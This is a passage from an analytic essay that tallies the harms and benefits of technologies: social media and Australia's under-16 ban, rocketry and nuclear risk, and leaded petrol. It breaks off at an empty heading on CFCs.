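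Four weeks is also a short time. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users would have paid for a month's collective break, only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Many may have wanted only a temporary break. But among Instagram users, 46 per cent would have paid for the break and 57 per cent preferred a world without the app, so it is unclear how wanting a month's break relates to wanting the product gone permanently.

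The students were on summer break, when social media may be worth more because friends are apart. They were mostly women and about 21 years old on average. The experiment did not include anyone who uses Facebook to sell furniture or keep up with relatives abroad. Its results cover only two apps and cannot be generalized to all social media.

### Experiments that paid people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median user wanted $100 to leave for that long. Those who left gained about an hour a day, saw more of their family and friends, and held less polarised views, but they also knew less about the news. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from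 the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

Outside academics ran a much larger study with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some left for the six weeks before the vote, and a comparison group left for only the first of those weeks. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either gain moves an average person to about the 52nd percentile. The Facebook gain seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram gain from women under 25, though the researchers treat those breakdowns as exploratory. An earlier paper from the same experiment found almost no effect on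 political polarisation or turnout, but people who left took less part in politics, mainly online.

These effects are small, and the weeks before a bitter election may have been an unusually good time to be offline. Still, people demanded $100 to give up Facebook and then felt slightly better without it, which is hard to reconcile with treating the price as a measure of how much they benefited from it. They may have misjudged how they would feel, used Facebook out of habit, or valued things that a mood index leaves out, such as hearing about a neighbour's party.

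The experiments also give little evidence about the trap itself, because they measure the effect of leaving while nearly all of one's friends stay. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer to measuring the campus-wide effect by using the different dates at which Facebook reached American colleges in its first years. Its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This estimate includes students who never joined, but Facebook in 2005 was a very different product, without short videos or an endless feed.

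### The dispute over adolescents

The students in the college experiment were all 18 or older, but the fiercest dispute is about younger users. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He also described a trap of the same kind, in which each child needs an account because the others have one. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) and concluded that it did not show social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. The committee found possible harms and benefits, which varied from child to child.

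The two sides can disagree even about the same trials. In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024), the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data by trial length. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by about 0.17 standard deviations, and breaks of a week or more made them feel better by about the same amount. If the first days off an app are unpleasant and the benefit comes later, averaging short and long trials would hide the benefit. The reanalysis is persuasive on that point, but most such trials recruit students or other young adults, who know that they have given up social media and can probably guess what the researchers expect.

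Most research on adolescents themselves follows them over time without changing what they do. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) used yearly data on Australians aged 12 to 18. Using social media for more than two hours a day was associated with a higher risk of depressive symptoms and poor well-being a year later, and the estimated risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13. Because the study measured symptoms a year after use, it is stronger evidence than a single survey, which cannot show whether unhappy children simply go online more. But heavy users may still have differed in other ways that later made them unhappy.

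This evidence suggests that social media does a small amount of harm on average, probably more to younger children. It does not support the claim that social media explains most of the rise in adolescent depression. But the average harm can be small even if a minority are seriously harmed. The sceptics' evidence is weakest on the collective effect that worries Haidt, because trials in which individuals quit on their own cannot detect what happens to a school when everyone joins.

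### Gains and harms outside the price

Neither a student's price for leaving TikTok nor a mood index measures how social networks affect a country's politics. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied VK, the main Russian network, during the 2011 protests. They found that a 10 per cent rise in the number of VK users in a city made a protest there 4.6 per cent more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 per cent. Anyone who thinks the protesters were right to object to a rigged election will count this as a gain, although most people who might have benefited from a fairer government were not at the protests, and many were not on VK.

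The same power to bring strangers together can help people commit violence. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that hostile posts about refugees on German Facebook predicted attacks on refugees, especially in towns with many users, and that the link weakened when Facebook or the internet went down. In 2017, Myanmar's army drove some 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. United Nations investigators reported the next year that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred there.

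No survey of users could measure these effects, because refugees were at risk of attack whether or not they had an account. Including the effects in the total would require estimating how many attacks or protests would have happened anyway, and then judging how much a fairer election is worth.

### Remedies and the first ban

In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bursztyn and colleagues argue that their findings are most relevant to features that make life worse for people who stay off an app. A company can win users with these features as well as by improving its product. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without accounts, and X, formerly Twitter, hides full threads. The brief suggests that regulators examine such features and change the default settings for notifications.

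The authors are more cautious about stronger measures. In their sample, a tax high enough to drive away every user would leave people better off on average, but they think closing the market would be unrealistic and would hurt those who value it. They see the trap as an extra reason to restrict children's use, but doubt that bans for adults make sense. They disclose that some of them founded Nomo, which encourages people to spend time away from social media together. Those founders have a commercial interest in the idea that people want to leave as a group.

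Australia has gone further than the brief recommends. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. If the trap is real, such a law could help even teenagers who like the apps, because it removes an entire age group at once, so nobody has to leave alone.

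Early reports were encouraging. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) cited the regulator's figures, in which the share of under-16s with accounts fell from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent. The regulator's fuller evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), was less favourable. Researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, since children can watch YouTube without logging in or borrow somebody else's account.

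Most children who still had accounts had not needed to cheat. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said that a platform had guessed their age wrongly. Among children who had used social media, the share whose parents did not know they used it rose from 23 to 33 per cent. Surveys that rely on parents' answers may therefore overstate what the ban has achieved.

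An independent study is consistent with this. *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that about two-thirds had encountered some kind of age check, most often a request to state their age or provide a photo, and that 15 to 19 per cent had used a fake account.

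According to Carroll (2026), in *'Worrying' study shows Australia's social media ban has made no 'meaningful difference'*, daily social media use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would also have risen without the ban, the law reduced it by more than the headline suggests. But the study had only 408 participants across the three age groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

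The best evidence for the trap in the Australian data is a change in what children believe about one another. The share who agreed that "kids my age who don't have social media are missing out" fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, and the share who thought most children their age used it fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, since being off an app should hurt less when fewer others seem to be on it. But eSafety notes that news coverage and discussion of the law could also have caused them.

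Children's well-being changed little, but four in five were still using the platforms, so this is weak evidence about the effects of keeping children off them. The evaluation also has no comparison group, because the law took effect everywhere in Australia on the same day.

The Australian case is mixed evidence about correction. The first national ban for under-16s came nineteen years after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, while researchers were still arguing about how much harm there was to correct. Writing about the Barnes study, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba observed that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*. The regulator plans to follow the same families until late 2027. If the platforms have closed most of the accounts by then and the children are no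 happier, that will be much stronger evidence against Haidt's explanation than anything from the first three months.

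## Rocketry: a record in which the largest harm has not happened

The first large rocket was the V-2, a ballistic missile with a warhead of about a tonne, which Germany began firing at cities in September 1944. About twice as many people died making it as died in its attacks.

### The V-2's two death tolls

The museum curator Michael Neufeld describes in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* how Hitler ordered rocket production underground after British bombers hit the Peenemünde rocket centre in August 1943, and how the SS sent prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to enlarge an old mine near Nordhausen. The prisoners slept in the tunnels while blasting went on day and night. By the end of that winter 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to certain death in other camps. Those 6,000 deaths exceeded the number that V-2 attacks would later cause, and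 they came months before the first launch against a city.

Neufeld's figures cover different groups of people:

| Group | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Allied civilians and soldiers in V-2 attacks, mainly in London and Antwerp | just over 5,000 |
| Prisoners who built the underground factory or worked on the V-2 there | at least 10,000 |
| All prisoners in the Mittelbau camp system around the factory | 20,000 to 25,000 |
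| Prisoners in other parts of the V-2 programme | unknown, perhaps up to 10,000 |

The figure of 20,000 to 25,000 is larger because Mittelbau grew to include camps where prisoners dug tunnels for aircraft factories. Neufeld assigns most of those deaths to the fighter programme, which finished none of its new tunnels near Nordhausen before the war ended. Some deaths are hard to assign to any weapon. Trains arrived from Auschwitz and Gross-Rosen in the last winter full of frozen bodies and dying survivors, and a British air raid on Nordhausen in April 1945 killed 1,500 sick prisoners. The rocket's estimated death toll depends on who did the counting and what they included in the V-2 programme, but on any of these figures production killed more people than the attacks did.

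The rocket was at least part of the cause of these prisoners' deaths. A defender of rocketry could reply, with good reason, that the SS killed them and would have worked them to death on something else. The SS held about 700,000 people in camps in mid-1944, and Neufeld points out that forced labour went into every weapon Germany produced after 1942. But the SS put these particular prisoners in the tunnels without barracks because of the rush to build the missile, and death rates fell sharply once they moved above ground.

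This harm stopped because the US Army reached Nordhausen in April 1945, not because anyone corrected it in the sense that Gates means. The victors then took the engineers and the leftover missiles home, and much of the later history of spaceflight starts with them. The Soviet R-7, which launched the first satellite in October 1957, was an intercontinental missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. The first American satellite went up the next year on a modified army missile from the team of Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development. Since the same rockets served as weapons and launchers, a tally of rocketry has to include both uses.

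### What GPS is worth, and compared with what

Most of the gains have come from satellites, which let forecasters follow a hurricane across an ocean and let ships call for help far from land. The best-known estimate of a satellite service's worth is for GPS, the American system that lets a receiver work out its position and the exact time. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, O’Connor and Gallaher (2019) put the gains to the American private sector between 1984 and 2017 at $1.4 trillion, within a range of $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Their team interviewed about 200 specialists and surveyed 1,000 smartphone users. They left out GPS's military value, the reason it was built, and advised readers to treat the result as a rough order of magnitude.

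The $1.4 trillion is the benefit of GPS over the next-best technology. For most industries that was Loran, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft had used since the Second World War. A Loran receiver calculates its position from the differences in arrival time between signals from several transmitters. The older version, Loran-C, was accurate to between 18 and 90 metres, and an improved version called eLoran to between 8 and 20 metres. GPS is accurate to between one centimetre and five metres, depending on the supporting equipment.

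Suppose a delivery firm saves $100 a day by using GPS instead of paper maps, but could have saved $70 a day with a good ground-based radio system. By O'Connor and Gallaher's method, the benefit of GPS is $30 a day. If the ground system would have stayed as crude as it was in 1980 and saved the firm only $20 a day, the benefit of GPS would be $80.

The choice matters most for mobile phones, which account for about half of the total. Network operators use the GPS time signal to synchronize their transmitters, and O'Connor and Gallaher estimated, from what subscribers would pay for faster service, that this enabled more than $650 billion of value. But eLoran is much closer to GPS in timing than in position. Its timing errors are 10 to 50 billionths of a second, compared with 10 for GPS, although its frequency is less stable. If engineers could have built equally fast networks around eLoran or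 some other clock, the total would fall to about $750 billion, below the bottom of the published range.

O'Connor and Gallaher's $1.4 trillion estimate already accounts for the likelihood that older radio navigation would have kept improving, which is a common and generally good objection to large estimates of this kind. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF) noted in a commentary on the study that the figure is a gain beyond what something like eLoran would have provided.

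RNTF complained that the study made GPS look too dispensable. O'Connor and Gallaher also estimated that a 30-day failure of all satellite navigation would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. RNTF found so low a figure very hard to believe, since it is less than 2 per cent of daily national output and firms have sized their truck fleets and survey crews on the assumption that GPS works. The critics may well be right about a sudden failure, but a country that had never had GPS would have had decades to build something else, so the loss from a failure is a poor guide to what GPS added. Fogel's estimate for railways and the $11,197 figure for car owners differed for the same reason.

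The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose laboratories worked on atomic clocks, sponsored the study. According to McTigue, in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System to the U.S. Private Sector*, NIST wanted to measure the return on federal research. A sponsor with that aim would presumably welcome a high estimate, but subtracting the benefits of a good alternative lowered it. The method also suits a tally of rocketry's effects, because a world without rockets would have had neither GPS nor its Russian and Chinese equivalents, and every substitute on O'Connor and Gallaher's list works without satellites.

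### Two false alarms

Nuclear missiles are much harder to place in a tally. Bombers could already deliver nuclear bombs before the United States put its first intercontinental missiles on alert in 1959, so a world without rockets would still have faced the danger of nuclear war. But a bomber needs hours to cross an ocean and its crew can turn back, while a missile takes about half an hour and nobody can recall it. Leaders who believe an attack is on its way have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles before the enemy's missiles arrive.

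On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America, showed a huge Soviet missile strike. Officers checked the data coming directly from warning satellites and radars, found no sign of a launch, and ended the alert after about six minutes. By then fighter aircraft had taken off, as had the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system.

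The Americans then built a separate centre for such tests, a correction made after a near miss rather than a disaster, but it did not prevent the next false alarm. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip costing less than a dollar made the displays show missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines before officers again found no missiles in the satellite and radar data.

The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre outside Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground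 radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

In 1979, independent instruments showed within minutes that the warning was wrong. Petrov had to decide before the radars could have seen a real attack, so he relied much more on his own judgement. Another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. That would not necessarily have led to war, because commanders above him could still have waited for the radars. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would probably not have launched on satellite warnings alone.

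We cannot calculate the risk of war from these incidents. If each serious false alarm had one chance in a hundred of ending in war, three of them in four years would add up to a risk of about 3 per cent. If the chance was one in 100,000, they added almost no risk. We also do not have a full list of false alarms, since Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s.

### The 2024 forecast

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked people how likely it is that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median estimate was 5 per cent among 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 10 per cent among 401 members of the public. It was 1 per cent among 41 "superforecasters", people who had predicted political events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments.

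These answers imply a large number of *expected deaths*, the number of deaths in an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 5 per cent probability implies at least 0.05 × 10 million = 500,000 expected deaths, and a 1 per cent probability implies at least 100,000. These are minimums because a catastrophe is defined here as killing at least 10 million people. Historical tallies of deaths from rocketry include none of these deaths because the catastrophe has not happened.

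At $11.3 million a life, the value that American road safety officials use, the $1.4 trillion gain from GPS is worth about 124,000 lives. That is slightly more than the expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' median forecast and a quarter of those implied by the experts'. The comparison is too rough to subtract one figure from the other, because the GPS figure covers one service in one country up to 2017, while the forecasts cover the whole world up to 2045 and include nuclear weapons that aircraft might deliver. Still, a tally that left out the expected deaths could easily show a net gain when the true result is a net loss.

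The forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent among experts and from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent among superforecasters. Those who gave high figures pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons to more countries and weakening arms control. Those who gave low figures stressed that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that the threat of retaliation deters attack, and that killing 10 million people would take strikes on major cities.

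The superforecasters have a better record than the experts, but mostly on questions that resolve within six months. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) explains why nobody has a comparable record on nuclear war. Forecasters learn to assign the right probabilities by checking their guesses against many outcomes, and there has been only one war with nuclear weapons and a handful of crises in which their use was even remotely plausible. The experts may know more about how those crises unfolded, but many of them work in a field that attracts people who worry about nuclear war.

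Older surveys give some idea of how much such estimates vary. In a 2005 survey of 79 specialists, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20 per cent, or about 2.2 per cent a year. No attack came, which is consistent with a forecast that put the chance of none at 80 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, experts' estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity worked out at about 0.11 per cent a year. Some of the difference arises because a single attack is much more likely than a war on that scale.

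The team has since written the study up as an article and presented it at Harvard in October 2025. The abstract in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* gives the same two medians. Both come from a single survey from spring 2024, so the article is not a second source of evidence and does not reflect later events.

Many strategists believe that nuclear missiles kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting a conventional war, which could have killed tens of millions. If so, missiles deserve credit for saving those lives, although a tally of actual events omits them, just as it omits the expected deaths. An optimist can reasonably count the lives saved, but only by accepting that events that never happened belong in the total.

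### What 67 quiet years can show

Optimists can also point out that the catastrophe has had plenty of time to happen. How much that proves depends on how likely the same record would be at a given yearly risk. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is *p* in each year, the chance of none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of none in the 67 years from 1959 to 2026 is 0.99⁶⁷, or about 0.51.

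The table applies this to three levels of risk. Its last column shows how likely someone should now consider each level if she thought all three equally likely in 1959 and has since learned only that no catastrophe occurred.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 67 quiet years | Her belief in 1959 | Her belief in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 33% | 59% |
| 1% | 51% | 33% | 32% |
| 3% | 13% | 33% | 8% |

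The years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 3 per cent. They do little to separate 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent, since even at 1 per cent there was about a 50 per cent chance of no catastrophe so far. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely would now favour the lower one by about 65 to 35. The difference matters because a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent gives about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next century, while 1 per cent gives about 63 per cent.

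The 2024 medians are consistent with the record. Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' 5 per cent is about 0.24 per cent a year and the superforecasters' 1 per cent is about 0.05 per cent. At those rates, the chances of 67 years without a catastrophe are 85 and 97 per cent. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, it would take about 300 years for the chance of having had no catastrophe to fall to one in twenty.

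The risk was not the same every year. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. A one-in-three risk in a single year, with no risk in any other, would give the same chance of surviving the whole period as a risk of about 0.6 per cent every year. The average does not show when the danger came, and it is little help in judging a future year unless we know whether that year will resemble 1962 or 1995.

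The optimist's best reply is that we have more evidence than the number of years without a nuclear war. Leaders repeatedly chose to step back in crises, and engineers have made accidental launches harder. This is reasonable, and the forecasters who gave low estimates of the risk used similar arguments. But the confidence then depends on judgements about leaders and machinery, on which experts differ, rather than on the length of the record.

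### Whether survivors see too few disasters

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the record is even less reassuring than this arithmetic suggests, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Any history that people can read will therefore contain too few catastrophes. The paper calls the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*.

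In their simplest example, a disaster on the scale of a giant volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have the disaster, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets that had no disaster gives 550 with people on them, of which only 50, or 9 per cent, have had the disaster. Scientists there who took 9 per cent as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

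In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, we underestimate the danger by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They mainly discuss natural hazards such as asteroids and eruptions, whose danger scientists estimate from craters and layers of ash.

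The effect would be much weaker for nuclear war even if their argument is right. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers it a global catastrophe but not a threat to humanity's existence. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war, the same formula with *P* at 50 per cent gives an underestimate of only about 6 per cent. Most wars that killed 10 million people would leave billions of survivors who could record them.

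In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that some catastrophes would be impossible to find in our past, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. In a forum discussion that Eli Rose (2024) began under the same title, the commenter trammell gave an example that can be restated in terms of planets. Suppose that 500 planets face a 50 per cent risk of extinction each year and 500 face a 10 per cent risk. After a year, people remain on 250 of the dangerous planets and 450 of the safer ones. A survivor who does not know which kind she lives on should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 50 per cent to 250/700, or about 36 per cent.

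She would make the same adjustment if the danger were rain and she had stayed dry for a year. Survival is evidence of safety because survivors are more common on safe planets, even though no survivor could have observed an extinction. On Trammell's reading, Ćirković and colleagues are right that it is a mistake to assume an event has no chance of happening because it never has. But that mistake has nothing to do with observers, since a person who concluded that it never rains in a town because it had not rained yet would be making it too.

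Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, found that a small part of the effect can remain if there are many planets and each person reasons as though she were a random draw from everybody who exists. In a two-planet version of the example, such a person ends up at about 38.5 per cent instead of 35.7 per cent. The difference is small and depends on a way of reasoning that Finnveden thinks unreasonable. I find Thomas's side stronger than the original claim, at least for anyone who begins with a range of possible risks and updates on the evidence.

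For nuclear missiles, the dispute changes little, because neither answer comes close to showing that the risk is low. If Thomas is right, the optimist may count all 67 years without nuclear war in full. Someone who began with even odds between a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and one of 1 per cent would then favour the lower figure by about 65 to 35. If the strongest version of the shadow argument were right, and applied to nuclear war, those years would not shift the odds at all.

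### After New START

Legislators had decades of car crashes to learn from, but nuclear danger has to be corrected mostly before the harm happens. The main way to do this has been arms control between the United States and Russia. Michigan Public's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026) reports the former American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller's estimate that each side had about 12,000 warheads pointed at the other at the height of the Cold War. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries also inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons.

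This supports the view that societies can control a dangerous technology, but the control lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits informally for another year, but President Donald Trump did not accept and called instead for a new treaty.

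New START's expiry did not set off an immediate arms race. Russia's foreign minister promised on 12 February that his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Few experts expected either country to add many warheads at once, partly because of the cost. The greater worry was that, without limits or inspections, each side would plan for the worst.

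The six months passed without a new agreement. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and that the two sides were not holding talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

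China complicates any successor treaty. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and argues that two-country agreements are no longer suitable. China has long refused to join talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

Some ways of reducing the risk of nuclear catastrophe do not need a treaty limiting the number of weapons. The experts in the 2024 survey estimated that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by about a quarter. They estimated that reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental or mistaken launch would cut it by a fifth, and that six such measures together would halve it. But they saw only a 15 per cent chance that a decision to set up the network would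 be made within three years.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their own statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue, and that Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

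## Leaded petrol and CFCs: harms found late

Unlike a nuclear war, the worst harm from leaded petrol and CFCs was already under way when the early tallies missed it.

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to create both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1921 he found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, which happens when fuel explodes too early in the cylinder and wastes power. The refrigerator coolants of the time could poison people or catch fire, so in 1928 he and his colleagues developed CFCs, which were neither toxic nor flammable. The American Chemical Society gave Midgley its highest award in 1941 and made him its president in 1944, the year he died.

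### Leaded petrol

Doctors had recognised lead poisoning for centuries, and workers who made the additive soon developed it. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died, some after violent hallucinations, and about 35 others went to hospital. Workers at other plants had died too. Midgley washed his hands in the additive and breathed its vapour in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had spent part of 1923 recovering from lead poisoning.

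The US Surgeon General called a public conference in May 1925, and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that the factory deaths were the smaller danger. He expected lead from exhaust pipes to poison people so gradually that nearly every car would depend on leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. A committee of experts then examined 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio over about seven months, saw no clear sign of illness from the fuel, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer experience might reveal slower damage and asked for more publicly funded research, but Congress never paid for it. Sales resumed in 1926, and within about ten years most American petrol contained lead.

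For the next forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati got most of its money from the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe argued that people had always carried some lead, that the body got rid of it about as fast as it came in, and that a level below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) did no harm. Part of his evidence that lead was natural came from Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. But their food and pottery contained lead, so he was comparing one exposed group with another.

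The geochemist Clair Patterson started out using lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, with no interest in petrol. Lead from the air, the water and his own equipment kept contaminating his samples, so he built an unusually clean laboratory. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as was natural. The gap now looks wider. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimated pre-industrial blood level of 0.016 µg/dL, and an American survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8 per cent of young children had more than 5 µg/dL, over 300 times as much.

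Industry money was only one reason that Patterson's warning met resistance. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, many public health specialists around 1970 were also sceptical. The children they saw with lead poisoning had mostly eaten flakes of old paint, and they feared that a campaign about petrol would take money away from repairing houses. Officials accepted high blood lead levels in children without symptoms, and *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* puts the American threshold for concern in the 1970s at 60 µg/dL. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in children's teeth and found that children with more lead did worse on IQ and language tests and behaved worse at school, although none had symptoms of poisoning.

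By then the United States was already removing lead from petrol, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers began fitting to 1975 models to reduce smog. Filling stations therefore had to sell unleaded petrol. A separate health rule of 1973 cut the amount of lead in the rest. American sales of leaded petrol for road cars ended in 1996. China tried a ban in Shanghai in 1997 and extended it to the whole country in 2000. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of Shanghai's children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent in one year, and to 5.8 per cent by 2006.

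Governments agreed at a 2002 summit in South Africa to phase out leaded petrol everywhere, according to *Potential Health Risks of Lead Exposure from Early Life through Later Life*. In July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars, though many light aircraft still burn it.

### Counting lost IQ points

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022). According to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, they estimated that lead in petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total. The average loss was 2.6 points a person, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. More than 170 million of those Americans, over half the population, had blood lead levels in early childhood of 5 µg/dL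 or more, which the study defined as worrying.

The researchers estimated childhood lead levels for people born in each year, converted them into lost IQ points using earlier studies, and multiplied by the number of people of each age. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so they estimated older people's exposure from how much leaded petrol the country had burned. This method is reasonable because blood lead and petrol lead fell together once the surveys started, but the people with the highest estimated losses include many whose blood nobody tested.

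A blood test also does not show whether the lead came from petrol, paint or water pipes, so some of the 824 million points may belong to other sources. Families near busy roads are often poorer, and statistical adjustments for income and parents' education may not remove all of that difference. The total also depends on how blood lead is converted into IQ points, because the first few micrograms seem to do the most damage. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study that estimated a loss of 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 µg/dL, and only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. A straight line from 0 to 30 would give a loss of 3.3 points at 10 µg/dL instead of 7.4. However, the total leaves out people who had died by 2015, people outside the United States, and harms other than lost IQ, including heart disease.

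Even a much smaller loss of IQ would be enough to condemn leaded petrol. American motorists burned roughly seven million tonnes of lead, which at two grams a gallon is about 3.5 trillion gallons of petrol. Suppose lead saved ten cents a gallon in today's money, compared with getting the same performance from more refining or from alcohol blends, which Midgley himself had tested. The total saving would be $350 billion, or about $425 for each lost IQ point. Economists usually estimate that one point changes lifetime earnings by thousands of dollars at least. If the true loss were a fifth of the estimate, the saving would still be only about $2,100 a point.

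### CFCs

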